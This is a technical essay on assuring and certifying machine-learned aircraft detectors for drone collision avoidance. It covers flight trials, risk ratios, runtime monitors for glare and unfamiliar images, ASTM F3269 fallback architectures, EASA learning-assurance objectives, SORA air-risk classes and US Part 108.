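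In four head-on encounters with the SR22, the aircraft first became visible at between 2,401 and 3,406 m. At a closing speed of 63 m/s, the gap shrinks by 756 m during the 12 seconds of processing, so only two of the four encounters leave the full 30 seconds. None of the three head-on encounters with the fixed-wing drone leaves that much time. Faster hardware would solve much of this problem, and the team expected a dedicated chip to speed up processing by a factor of ten or more.

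| Trial | Who ran it | Encounters | Conditions | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Jennings | Canadian government laboratory | 80, with two aircraft types | One flying area, eight flights from May 2022 to January 2023 | Low sun behind the intruder, gliders, balloons, a small drone's vibration |
| Dolph and colleagues | NASA-led team | 10, with one light aeroplane and one drone | One airfield, two autumn days, clear or partly cloudy | Intruders below the horizon, live avoidance, poor visibility |
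| Casia trials described by Hughes | Manufacturer | 16,000 | Desert within 100 miles of Reno, over three years | Head-on approaches, woodland, wet climates |

Safety rules partly explain the gaps in the Canadian trials. The pilots had to see each other before they came within one nautical mile, so nobody flew with a low sun behind the intruder. A drone's camera has to work in those conditions without a human pilot's help. The 2025 flights by Kapoor and colleagues included live avoidance and intruders below the horizon, but there were only 12 flights.

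Public collections of images offer far more variety than any of these trials. Amazon's, for example, covers several thousand stretches of flight. But the images are recorded in advance, so if the detector finds the intruder and the drone should turn left, the next image still shows the view straight ahead. Ghosh and colleagues counted the encounters with a steady track before the intruder came close. This tests whether the warning comes in time, but not whether the manoeuvre works or whether the tracker keeps tracking the intruder during a sharp turn.

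### A good risk ratio from poor images

If the risk ratio measures what matters, a regulator might reasonably accept a good ratio and ignore the training images. The ratio covers the tracker and controller as well as the detector, and it is not affected by harmless differences, such as the lower precision under stratus in AVOIDDS. Nobody would need to argue about which training proportions are right, because a detector that avoids collisions is good however its developers trained it.

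Nobody can measure the risk ratio directly over all flight conditions, so most encounters have to be simulated, and the simulation needs images too. If its terrain is smoother than real woodland, or its haze more even than real smoke, the detector will perform better in the simulator than in the air, and the estimated risk ratio will be too low. The rendered images, like the training images, therefore have to be judged for completeness, representativeness and bias.

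Some simulations use a detection curve, such as the straight line above, instead of rendering images. The curve comes from image tests, so it can be no better than the images used in those tests. A simulation that draws each detection independently from such a curve also understates the risk from a detector that misses the same aircraft in image after image.

Encounter models built from transponder or ADS-B data have the same gaps as those records, and simple models assume straight flight paths, which do not suit gliders or crop dusters. Ellis and Borshchova call for models specific to each region and aircraft type, but much of the information needed to model non-cooperative aircraft does not exist.

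Finally, a risk ratio is an average, so like an image score, it can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose gliders make up 3% of dangerous encounters and the system never detects one, so its risk ratio for gliders is 1. If its ratio for all other aircraft is 0.07, the overall ratio is 0.97 × 0.07 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.098. The system would meet the strictest limit that Ellis and Borshchova list, 0.1, while giving glider pilots no protection.

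Developers therefore still need to scrutinize the images, but they can use the risk ratio to decide where to focus. They can change the detection rate in one condition at a time, recompute the ratio, and spend most effort on images of the conditions that change it most. With the Canadian counts and 30% of intruders below the horizon, halving the misses below the horizon would reduce the lower bound on the ratio by 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for halving those above it.

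## Detecting unfamiliar images in flight

Even carefully chosen training images will miss some flight conditions. Rather than try to cover every condition, a developer can have the drone check in flight whether the images cover its current conditions. Engineers call the component that does this a runtime monitor. If it detects smoke and sends the drone home, the vision system doesn't have to work in smoke. An image unlike those the data were meant to cover is called an out-of-distribution input.

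Without a monitor, untested conditions add their full share of encounters, *s*, to the limit on the miss rate. If a monitor recognises a share *c* of those encounters, and the drone then stays safe without its detector, they add only *s*(1 − *c*). If smoke affects 2% of encounters and the monitor recognises 90% of them, the addition falls from 2% to 0.2%. Paragliders would still add almost their full share, because they change too little of the image for a monitor to recognise them.

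### Three layers of checks

The simplest monitors compare the flight with the stated conditions of the operational design domain (ODD). Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, tried this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on a six-rotor drone whose learned component looked for people on a landing site. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a virtual fence around an airfield. Ordinary software checked the drone's sensor readings against these limits. The fence also kept the background familiar, since trees, streets and houses lay outside it. A drone that looks for aircraft could similarly use its clock, position and heading to work out whether the sun is in the picture.

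A second layer measures the image itself. Torens and colleagues computed brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges. Haze tends to lower saturation, and blur removes edges. The monitor rejects an image if its values rarely or never occurred in training. Separate limits on each property can miss an odd combination, such as a dark image full of sharp edges, so they also used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the training average, taking into account how the properties vary together. A stricter limit should leave the detector with easier images, but it also makes the detector unavailable more often.

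The third layer uses learned models. An autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning. Another method runs several networks on the same image and treats disagreement as a warning. Both methods are weak at detecting a missed aircraft. Such a small target barely affects the reconstruction error, and the networks may all return no bounding box, which counts as agreement.

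Learned monitors also raise the same certification problem as the networks they monitor. Christensen and colleagues left them out of their method for deriving an ODD because a learned monitor would need its own training, assurance and ODD. Cima and colleagues describe a taxiing system whose designers included an autoencoder but did not trust it to enforce safety.

### An aircraft in the glare

Suppose the 4,290 by 2,800 pixel camera described earlier faces a low sun, and the glare overexposes an area of 512 by 512 pixels, 2.2% of the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rest of the picture has an average brightness of 0.50 and a contrast (standard deviation) of 0.15.

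| | Picture without glare | Whole picture with glare | Glare area alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Contrast | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 |

Inside the glare, the sky would register 1.30 if the scale went that high, and an aircraft 20% darker would register 1.04. The camera records both as 1.00, so the aircraft is missing from the image the network receives, and no amount of training would let the network detect it. A monitor that measures the whole picture finds normal brightness and slightly better contrast than before, so only a check on the glare area reveals the problem.

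The areas have to be small, because a glare spot of 64 by 64 pixels would raise the average of a 512-pixel tile only from 0.50 to 0.51. But the image contains about 2,900 areas of 64 by 64 pixels, so a check that wrongly flags one area in a thousand raises about three false alarms per image. Marking a flagged area as blind therefore makes more sense than rejecting the whole image.

A blind area still matters because an intruder on a collision course can stay in front of the sun until impact. If the drone turns, slows or descends, the intruder's bearing starts to drift and the intruder moves out of the glare. The drone has to make this maneuver without knowing whether an intruder is there.

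### Why brightening a dark image does not help

Many vision systems adjust every image to a standard brightness before the network processes it. For example, a camera that stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255 might, in good light, record a hillside as 100 and an aircraft in front of it as 92. At dusk, with a twentieth of the light, the values should be 5 and 4.6, but the camera rounds both to 5. Multiplying by 20 sets both to 100, so the image has normal brightness again but the aircraft is indistinguishable from the hillside.

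Brightening can also create false targets. If electronic noise raises one pixel from 5 to 6, the adjustment raises it to 120. The resulting speck differs from the hillside by more than twice as much as the real aircraft did in daylight.

Cima and colleagues point out that normalising an image only moves the abnormality to another parameter, which the developer may not be tracking. Here that parameter is the factor of 20, so the monitor has to check it. A longer exposure would gather more light before the rounding, but on a vibrating drone it would also blur a target a few pixels wide. In a joint project of the FAA and Daedalean, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues limited exposure to 5 milliseconds, and in poor light their images were darker than the scene looked to the human eye (*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, 2021).

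### What monitors caught in tests

The newest measurements, from a runway detector, are discouraging. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a small version of YOLO. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. Another checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The third compared the network's internal values for each detection with those for correct detections in training. The test used 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images under a strict rule for how well a box must fit the runway.

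The team reported its results as shares of all images. Converted into rates, they are:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because their separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain. This is weak evidence, since the gains from three monitors that rejected images at random would add up in much the same way. The position check was meant to enforce the limits of the permitted approach, so it is somewhat unfair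 to count it as mistaken, as the table does, whenever the detector was right about an image taken outside those limits.

The team then degraded the images artificially. The check on image properties gave these results:

| Degradation | Detector wrong | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
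| Strong extra brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% |

In heavy fog and strong light, the check rejected nearly everything, although the detector was still right in 71% of the heavy-fog images. It was detecting the conditions rather than the detector's errors, which would suit a drone that has to land when fog comes in. The blur is more worrying because it resembles condensation on a lens. It almost doubled the detector's error rate, yet the check rejected a smaller share of the wrong results than of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues accept frequent rejection of rare, degraded images, but say the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

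Checks on geometry look more promising for runways. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method from satellite navigation that tests whether redundant measurements agree. The network predicts several points on the runway, and the monitor measures how badly they fit together. On normal images, the misfit closely followed the theoretical distribution. When the researchers simulated a 184 m error in the position of the runway's far end, the misfit separated these cases from the normal ones. A drone can't easily use this method to detect other aircraft, because an unknown aircraft three pixels wide has no known shape to check against, and an aircraft that the detector missed has no predicted points.

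The earlier FAA and Daedalean project reported better figures for an easier task. Four networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, each estimated the runway's geometry from a small image cut out around it. The monitor combined their disagreement with the uncertainty each network gave for its own estimate, and was mainly meant to reject cut-outs that contained no runway. At the chosen threshold, it accepted 96.4% of the valid cut-outs, and 98.6% of those it accepted were valid. At a looser threshold, it accepted 99.1% of the valid cut-outs, but only 87.6% of those it accepted were valid. These figures don't give the share of invalid cut-outs that the monitor rejected, which also depends on how many there were.

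The valid cut-outs it rejected showed runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close. A similar monitor on a drone might reject distant aircraft, which the drone most needs to detect early. Even with a false rejection rate of 3.6%, a camera taking ten images per second would have a valid image rejected about every three seconds. The drone would therefore have to wait for several rejections in a row before reacting, which would leave it less warning time.

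### A trusted monitor around an untrusted function

Some engineers want to use monitors instead of proving the design quality of the learned component. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes how. An unassured complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the output. A monitor built to conventional standards checks the function or the aircraft. If either approaches a set limit, a switch transfers control to a recovery function, also conventionally assured, and may later transfer it back. The monitor has to act far enough before the limit to allow for detection, switching and recovery.

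In ASTM's example, a system on F-16 fighters takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the unassured function. The monitor needs only the aircraft's motion and a terrain map, and the recovery maneuver is a pull-up.

ASTM allows this arrangement only where the monitor and the recovery function both work. For example, if a drone can recognise fog and darkness, and can land anywhere on its route except where it crosses a motorway, the arrangement can be used in fog or darkness except over the motorway.

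In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels and colleagues at DLR propose a related scheme for drones. Each learned component is specialised for a narrow operational design domain (ODD), such as daytime or one phase of flight, and a certifiable monitor enforces the limits. They link this to approval based on the risk of a particular operation, which already restricts where and when a drone may fly.

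A narrower ODD also needs fewer images. If the power-line drone flew only in summer and in visibility above 20 km, the number of combinations of conditions would fall from 390,625 to 31,250. Operators can enforce the season limit by checking the date. The visibility limit is harder to enforce, because a weather station may be miles from the drone and the image check in the tests by Dario and colleagues was unreliable in light fog.

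### The dispute over monitors and fallbacks

Cima and colleagues criticised the 2017 edition of F3269, which EASA did not recognise as a way to comply with its rules. They argued that recognising an unsafe situation can be as hard as the task being monitored. A monitor would have to find a helicopter itself to flag that the detector had missed it. If a monitor could do that, the designers would do better to build the ability into the detector.

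This is right about individual misses, but a monitor can still recognise conditions in which misses are likely, such as glare or darkness. A drone with an ADS-B receiver can also calculate where a broadcasting aircraft should appear in the picture. If the vision system finds nothing there at a range where it should, the monitor has detected a miss without analysing the image. This would not reveal a missed glider that isn't broadcasting, but repeated misses of broadcasting aircraft would suggest a dirty lens or unsuitable light, which affects the detection of gliders too.

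Cima and colleagues also doubt that a safe fallback always exists. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but a runway may be a bad place to stop. A passenger aircraft in flight can't stop or land on the spot. A small multirotor drone has more choices, and nobody on board to be hurt. It can hover, descend, return along a route it has just flown, or land in a field. Fixed-wing drones can't hover, but many can circle down to a chosen spot.

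A drone descending at an assumed 3 m/s takes 40 seconds to reach the ground from 120 m, and in that time an aircraft at 120 knots covers about 2.5 km. The drone therefore has to start descending when its camera becomes unreliable, without waiting for a sign of traffic. It could still meet an aircraft at low height, because crop dusters fly just above fields and helicopters land in them.

Landing can also endanger people below. The detector that Torens and colleagues flew was meant to check a landing site for people, so a fallback that relied on it would need a second learned component to make up for a failure in the first. An operator can avoid this by choosing fenced or remote landing sites before the flight and storing them in the drone, which then needs only its position to reach them.

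Another objection is that switching between functions can create new interactions that are hard to analyse. Cima and colleagues cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of arrangement. The 2021 edition of F3269 requires designers to analyse delays, prevent harmful jolts at the switch and detect failures of the monitor. It also advises them to prevent rapid switching back and forth and to set an acceptable false alarm rate. The analysis remains hard even with these rules.

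Even a perfect monitor would only report the detector's failures and would not help the detector find aircraft. ASTM largely agrees. It tells designers not to use the arrangement as a substitute for good design and says it will not suit every case. Cima and colleagues prefer to treat the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor as one system that needs a high assurance level, even when an outer safety monitor is present.

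Their position is stronger for drone collision avoidance, because the detector can fail when nothing looks unusual. On a clear summer day, with a clean lens and the sun behind the camera, every monitor may indicate normal conditions while the detector misses a grey aircraft in front of woodland. No fallback manoeuvre would start, and the drone's safety would depend on whether the training images included enough aircraft like that one.

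## What regulators ask for and how drones are approved

An aviation authority can deal with the risk of that missed grey aircraft in three ways. It can examine how the developer chose and checked the training images, an approach EASA calls learning assurance. It can measure how well the whole avoidance system works and leave the images to the developer. Or it can restrict the drone to airspace where it will rarely meet another aircraft, so a weak detector does less harm.

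| Route | What the authority accepts | What it demands about training images |
|---|---|---|
| Learning assurance | The design of the learned detector | Written requirements, and evidence that the images meet them |
| System performance | Measured results of the avoidance system | Usually nothing directly |
| Operating limits | Particular flights under stated conditions | Nothing, if the remaining risk is low enough |

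### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the whole aircraft to each program, and tests run back up the right side. For learned components, EASA bends the V into a W to make room for the data and the training. Applied to a drone's detector, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write requirements for the detector, define its operational design domain (ODD) and state what the images must contain.
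2. They collect, label and prepare the images, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a network design and a training method, train the network and run it on the test set.
4. They convert the network for the drone's computer and run the test set again, because the conversion can change the output.
5. They confirm that they completed every check on the data and the training, and that the checks were the right ones.
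6. They test the detector within the complete system against the original requirements.

The tracker and the avoidance software contain no learned parts, so they go through the ordinary V process in parallel. Developers will repeat parts of the W many times. For example, if results against woodland are poor, they may go back and collect more images or narrow the ODD.

Version control covers all the data sets and the tools that processed them. A reviewer should be able to trace each image to its source and reproduce every change made to it. If someone deleted 400 blurred images before training, the record should show it.

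The process comes from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, which is guidance, not regulation. EASA can apply this guidance to a particular product through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how an applicant will handle a novel design feature. Following the guidance does not guarantee approval.

### The data objectives

The concept paper gives each task a code. These matter most for the images:

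| Objective | What the developer does | Example for the power-line drone |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Defines the operating parameters of the ODD | Distance, background, sun, haze |
| DA-04 | Writes requirements for the data | Every pair of values in at least 100 images |
| DA-07 | Has experts review the requirements | Local pilots notice that paragliders are missing |
| DM-01 | Collects images that fit the ODD | Flights in every season |
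| DM-07 | Checks the data against the requirements at each step | Label errors, gaps, wrong proportions |
| DM-08 | Confirms at the end that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate | Reopens the ODD if test flights met paragliders |

DA-04 covers the completeness and representativeness of the data, the independence of the data sets from one another, the accuracy of the labels and the origin of each image. It also covers timeliness, meaning confidence that the data still apply when the product is in use. For example, images collected before electric air taxis entered service could become outdated once those aircraft are flying.

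Under DM-07, EASA lists ways that errors and bias enter the data, including collecting everything from one source, using different cameras for development and operation, and removing images presumed to be outliers. A drone developer could make all three mistakes by filming at one airfield, using a more expensive camera than the drone carries, and deleting smoky images as outliers.

DM-08 requires the developer to reassess the ODD itself as well as compare the images with it. If the ODD omits paragliders, a data set that matches it perfectly would pass the comparison but could still fail the reassessment. The developer can finish this step only once the detector works on the flight computer, and so may discover a serious omission very late.

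Objectives LM-16 and IMP-12 call for performance results that cover all pairs of ODD parameters, first for the trained network and then for the finished component. The drone ODD has 28 such pairs, which give 700 pairs of values. This is the most concrete protection against bias in EASA's list, because a good average cannot make up for a missing result. Like any pairwise check, it can still miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together.

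EASA sets no minimum number of images and no maximum acceptable mismatch. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that developers have objectives but no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. Werner tries to fill part of this gap with a framework that traces conditions from the whole system down to the network. The framework was tested on a collision-avoidance network that does not process images. For image data, each applicant has to propose its own limits and persuade EASA to accept them.

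The requirement to keep training and test images independent is partly negotiable. For low-criticality components, EASA would consider letting the two sets share an agreed proportion of images. If 20% of the test images were also in the training set, and the detector found every aircraft in those but only 80% in the rest, it would score 84%, although its detection rate on new images is 80%. Elsewhere, the same guidance rules out any overlap for safety-related applications. A collision-avoidance camera is safety-related even at a low assurance level, so its developer should follow the stricter rule.

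### Bought-in networks and new places

Few companies train a detector from scratch. Many start with a public network trained on everyday photographs and train it further on images of aircraft, as Gariel and colleagues did. EASA calls this transfer learning and accepts it, but applies nearly all the data objectives to the new images.

The requirements are more lenient for a network that a company buys ready-made and uses unchanged. The buyer has to prepare only a test set, and the data objectives apply to that set. Evidence about the training comes from the supplier's documents if they are good enough. The authority may therefore never see the original training images, so the buyer's test has to reveal any weakness they caused. The buyer must also switch off functions it does not need, which might include a general-purpose detector's ability to recognise dogs and buses.

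If a developer reuses an approved detector for a different function, almost every objective applies again. EASA gives the example of reusing a network that detects only aircraft to detect drones. Using the detector for the same function in a new location takes less work, but the developer must still collect, label and check images for whatever has changed. A detector approved for desert routes, for example, would need woodland images before flying over woodland. Changing the flight computer requires no new images, but the developer must repeat DM-08.

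### The European proposal and its reach

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act and proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article on the proposal, EASA says training, validation and test data must accurately represent operating conditions. Organisations would also have to define those conditions, keep the data traceable, keep the three sets independent, and check the data's quality and labels.

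EASA told Halldale that the proposal puts strong emphasis on managing bias, particularly where personal or sensitive data are involved. That wording leans towards fairness between people, so the provision on data that represent the operating conditions is more useful for drones. Under the concept paper, developers should avoid unfair bias as far as it could affect performance and safety, which is closer to the problem with drones.

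The rulemaking as a whole covers drones. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists the EU regulations on unmanned aircraft and their operation among those to be amended, and drone manufacturers among the parties affected. But the first proposal contains only the general framework, which a second will connect to the rules for each field of aviation. The second proposal was expected in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). Comments on the first closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

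The degree of automation creates another gap. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts systems by the role left to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, like a camera that shows an intruder to a remote pilot. A Level 2 system acts by itself under human oversight, like a drone that turns away while its pilot watches and can intervene. A Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention in real time.

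The November proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it excludes Level 3. Yet small drones have the most reason to use Level 3, because a 20-second warning gives a remote pilot very little time. EASA addressed Level 3 systems in June 2026 in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, including cases where the person is remote or absent. That document is also guidance and is still a draft.

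For now, EASA also bars learned components from the most critical assurance levels, A and B, and forbids developers to lower the assurance level of items inside a learned component. A company therefore cannot pair two detectors and claim that each needs less scrutiny because the other will catch its misses. Approved networks also may not keep learning in service. Developers can add a drone's images of an unfamiliar aircraft to a future training set, but they must then retrain and test the network and submit the new version as a controlled change.

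### The industry standard and the FAA

EASA's guidance leaves many methods to a standard that SAE and EUROCAE are writing together, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first users may have the requirements for six months before they have the examples.

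After the standard is published, a regulator must still accept it as a way to comply with its rules before applicants can use it to gain approval. EASA declined to accept the 2017 edition of ASTM's standard on runtime monitors.

The FAA has set out principles more than detailed data objectives. Its 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance separates learned systems, which are fixed before they enter service, from learning systems, which keep changing. A drone detector with frozen weights is a learned system, the easier kind to assure. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on industry standards where they exist. Until the FAA accepts a standard such as ARP6983, applicants must agree with the agency, project by project, on what evidence to provide about their images.

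### Performance under the SORA

Most small drones in Europe never go through this kind of design approval. For flights of moderate risk, the operator prepares a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), using the JARUS method whose risk-ratio limits appeared earlier. An aviation authority checks the assessment before authorising the operation.

The operator first assesses the risk to people on the ground, then puts the airspace in an air-risk class (ARC) from a to d. Class a is airspace where a drone will hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, for instance right beside a tall structure. Busy airspace near large airports belongs in class d. Operators can lower the class before take-off by choosing another place, height or hour, if they can show that this reduces encounters. The risk that remains determines how well the drone must detect and avoid traffic in flight:

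| Remaining class | Highest risk ratio | Traffic to detect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | no limit | no requirement | none |
| ARC-b | 0.66 | about 50% | the operator's declaration |
| ARC-c | 0.33 | about 90% | evidence from the operator |
| ARC-d | 0.1 | set by industry standards | evidence verified by a competent third party |

The avoidance system must also fail no more than once in 100 flight hours in class b, once in 1,000 in class c and once in 100,000 in class d. These limits are easy to apply when a computer stops working, but harder when a detector misses a glider, because nothing has broken.

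None of these requirements mentions training images, and a detector with a serious weakness can meet some of them. Suppose 40% of the crewed aircraft on a route broadcast their position, and the drone has a radio receiver to detect them and a camera to detect the rest. The camera has to detect one in six of the remaining aircraft to bring the total to 50%, and five in six to bring it to 90%. The camera in the Canadian trials missed all 18 intruders that flew below the horizon. If 30% of intruders fly below the horizon, it would still detect about 68% of the aircraft that don't broadcast, assuming every detection is early enough. The total would be 81%, well above the requirement for class b.

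The same drone does not meet the requirement for class c, so its developer would have a reason to improve the images. Operators could also satisfy class c with a receiver and no camera if 90% of aircraft had transmitters. Mobility Alliance's *White Paper BVLOS UAS Operations* (2025) says too few crewed aircraft broadcast for operators to meet the SORA's requirements, and recommends that EASA promote transmitters for traffic up to 1,000 feet.

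### Limiting the flight instead

Lowering the air-risk class can also reduce scrutiny of the drone. The SORA combines the air and ground risks into an assurance level (SAIL) from I to VI. An operation in class c has a SAIL of at least IV, so EASA has to verify the drone's design. In class b, over sparsely populated ground, the SAIL can be as low as II, which lets the operator rely largely on declarations.

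For example, an operator plans to inspect a power line through a valley that belongs in class c. Traffic records show that helicopters use the valley only at weekends, so the operator agrees to fly only from Monday to Friday, and the authority accepts class b. Although the detector and its training images are unchanged, the permitted risk ratio doubles from 0.33 to 0.66, the share of traffic the drone must detect falls from 90% to 50%, and the authority accepts a declaration instead of evidence.

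This trade is sound as long as the traffic estimate is right. But the estimate will often come from broadcasts, so both the operating limits and the training images may leave out aircraft that don't broadcast. A second check of the images would then be most useful on the routes where nobody requires one.

### Part 108 and silent aircraft

In the United States, the proposed Part 108 rule would replace individual waivers with standing conditions for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining the type certificate that larger aircraft need. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025. Ryan reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July 2026, and that the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December.

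The proposed Part 108 would also change the right-of-way rules by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, or to aircraft in the controlled airspace around larger airports (Classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas.

Where the new priority applies, a radio receiver could cover most of a drone's legal duty to avoid traffic. The quality of a detector's training images would then hardly matter for approval, though it would still matter to a glider pilot. Klang's argument that other pilots cannot see small drones in time applies here, because the rule would require the glider pilot to yield. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal, and GAO later found gaps in the FAA's plans for collision avoidance between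 drones and crewed aircraft.

In the excepted places, a drone that has to yield to silent aircraft must detect them directly. Its ODD would differ from that of the power-line drone, because the background would be mostly buildings instead of woodland, and aircraft near a heliport climb, descend and turn more than aircraft on a straight route. A change in the law can therefore mean that a set of training images no longer represents the conditions in which the drone must detect aircraft.

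### What authorities have approved

Camera systems have flown under operational approvals for several years. In 2019 the Kansas Department of Transportation, with FAA permission, flew a drone beyond the pilot's sight to inspect a power line, using an onboard Casia camera system and no observers along the route. In May 2024 Amazon announced that the FAA would let its delivery drones fly beyond their pilots' sight. Amazon had given the FAA engineering information on its onboard detect and avoid system, and had shown FAA inspectors how the drone steered away from aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon.

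Both approvals allow a named operator to fly a particular drone under stated conditions, and the authority can take the route, traffic and procedures into account. A certificate for the detector's design would let other manufacturers install it, relying on evidence already accepted. Amazon's demonstrations showed that its system could avoid a balloon, but another company could not tell from them whether the detector would find a glider against a wet hillside in Norway.

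Certification of a learned traffic detector has moved more slowly. Daedalean worked with the American avionics maker Avidyne on PilotEye, a camera system that warns the pilots of light aircraft about traffic. The companies applied for FAA approval, but an application only starts the examination of a design and does not show that it has passed. EASA's worked examples for aircraft include Daedalean's runway guidance and a Boeing taxiing system but no traffic detector, and EASA has only partly applied its objectives to those examples. For drones, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detect and avoid as an intended use of AI.

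Even if PilotEye were certified, that would not be enough to approve it for a small drone. PilotEye assists a pilot who is also looking out, and other aircraft at its height appear mostly against the sky. Under EASA's rules on reuse, moving the network to a drone with a different camera, a lower flight path and no pilot on board would require revisiting the ODD and obtaining new images to cover it.

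### How much to ask of a low-risk drone

There are good reasons for proportionate rules. Testing for a miss rate of no more than 1% in every combination of background, sun and haze would take about 97,000 encounters. No small company could fly that many, and it would make little sense to require them for a drone that stays beside a power line and meets one aircraft a year. The alternative is often a crewed helicopter flying close to the same wires. Strict rules could leave that crew at risk while protecting other pilots from a much rarer collision. EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the reliance on the system, and AIN quotes the agency as supporting "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

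A blog post on the June draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft goes further: a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where failures would be most severe. Whether operations count as safer would depend largely on what they are compared with. A camera that halves the risk of collision clearly benefits a drone that would fly anyway, but if the drone flies only because it has the camera, it exposes other aircraft to a new risk.

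The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems in aviation must meet the same standards as any other system, and that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. This position is partly compatible with proportionality, because conventional software also needs less evidence at level D than at level A. The disagreement is over what evidence the least critical systems still need.

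The strongest reason to keep asking about training images even for low-risk operations is that small risks add up across approvals. Suppose an authority accepts one near collision in 100,000 flight hours, and an operator flies 500 hours a year. That operator can expect one near collision in 200 years, which looks negligible in a single application. If 1,000 operators buy the same drone, the fleet can expect five a year. The drones will also share any weakness in the detector, so the near collisions may all involve one type of aircraft, such as gliders. Each authority sees one application, and none has examined the design that the applications share.

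Experience in service may not expose such a weakness. EASA wants organisations to record data during operation and check for declining performance. But a detector that misses a glider records nothing unusual, and the glider pilot may never notice the drone. Years of flights without a reported incident could then count as evidence that the detector works, even if it has missed every glider it encountered.

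Authorities could correct this without demanding full learning assurance. They could require operators to keep a random sample of ordinary images, including those in which the detector found nothing, and have people search them for aircraft. Several operators with the same drone could pool their samples. A random sample from a rural route with one encounter a year would contain almost no aircraft, so the operators would have to add staged flights with gliders and other aircraft that do not broadcast. Operators across the fleet could share the cost, and the new images would give the manufacturer evidence about conditions missing from the training set.
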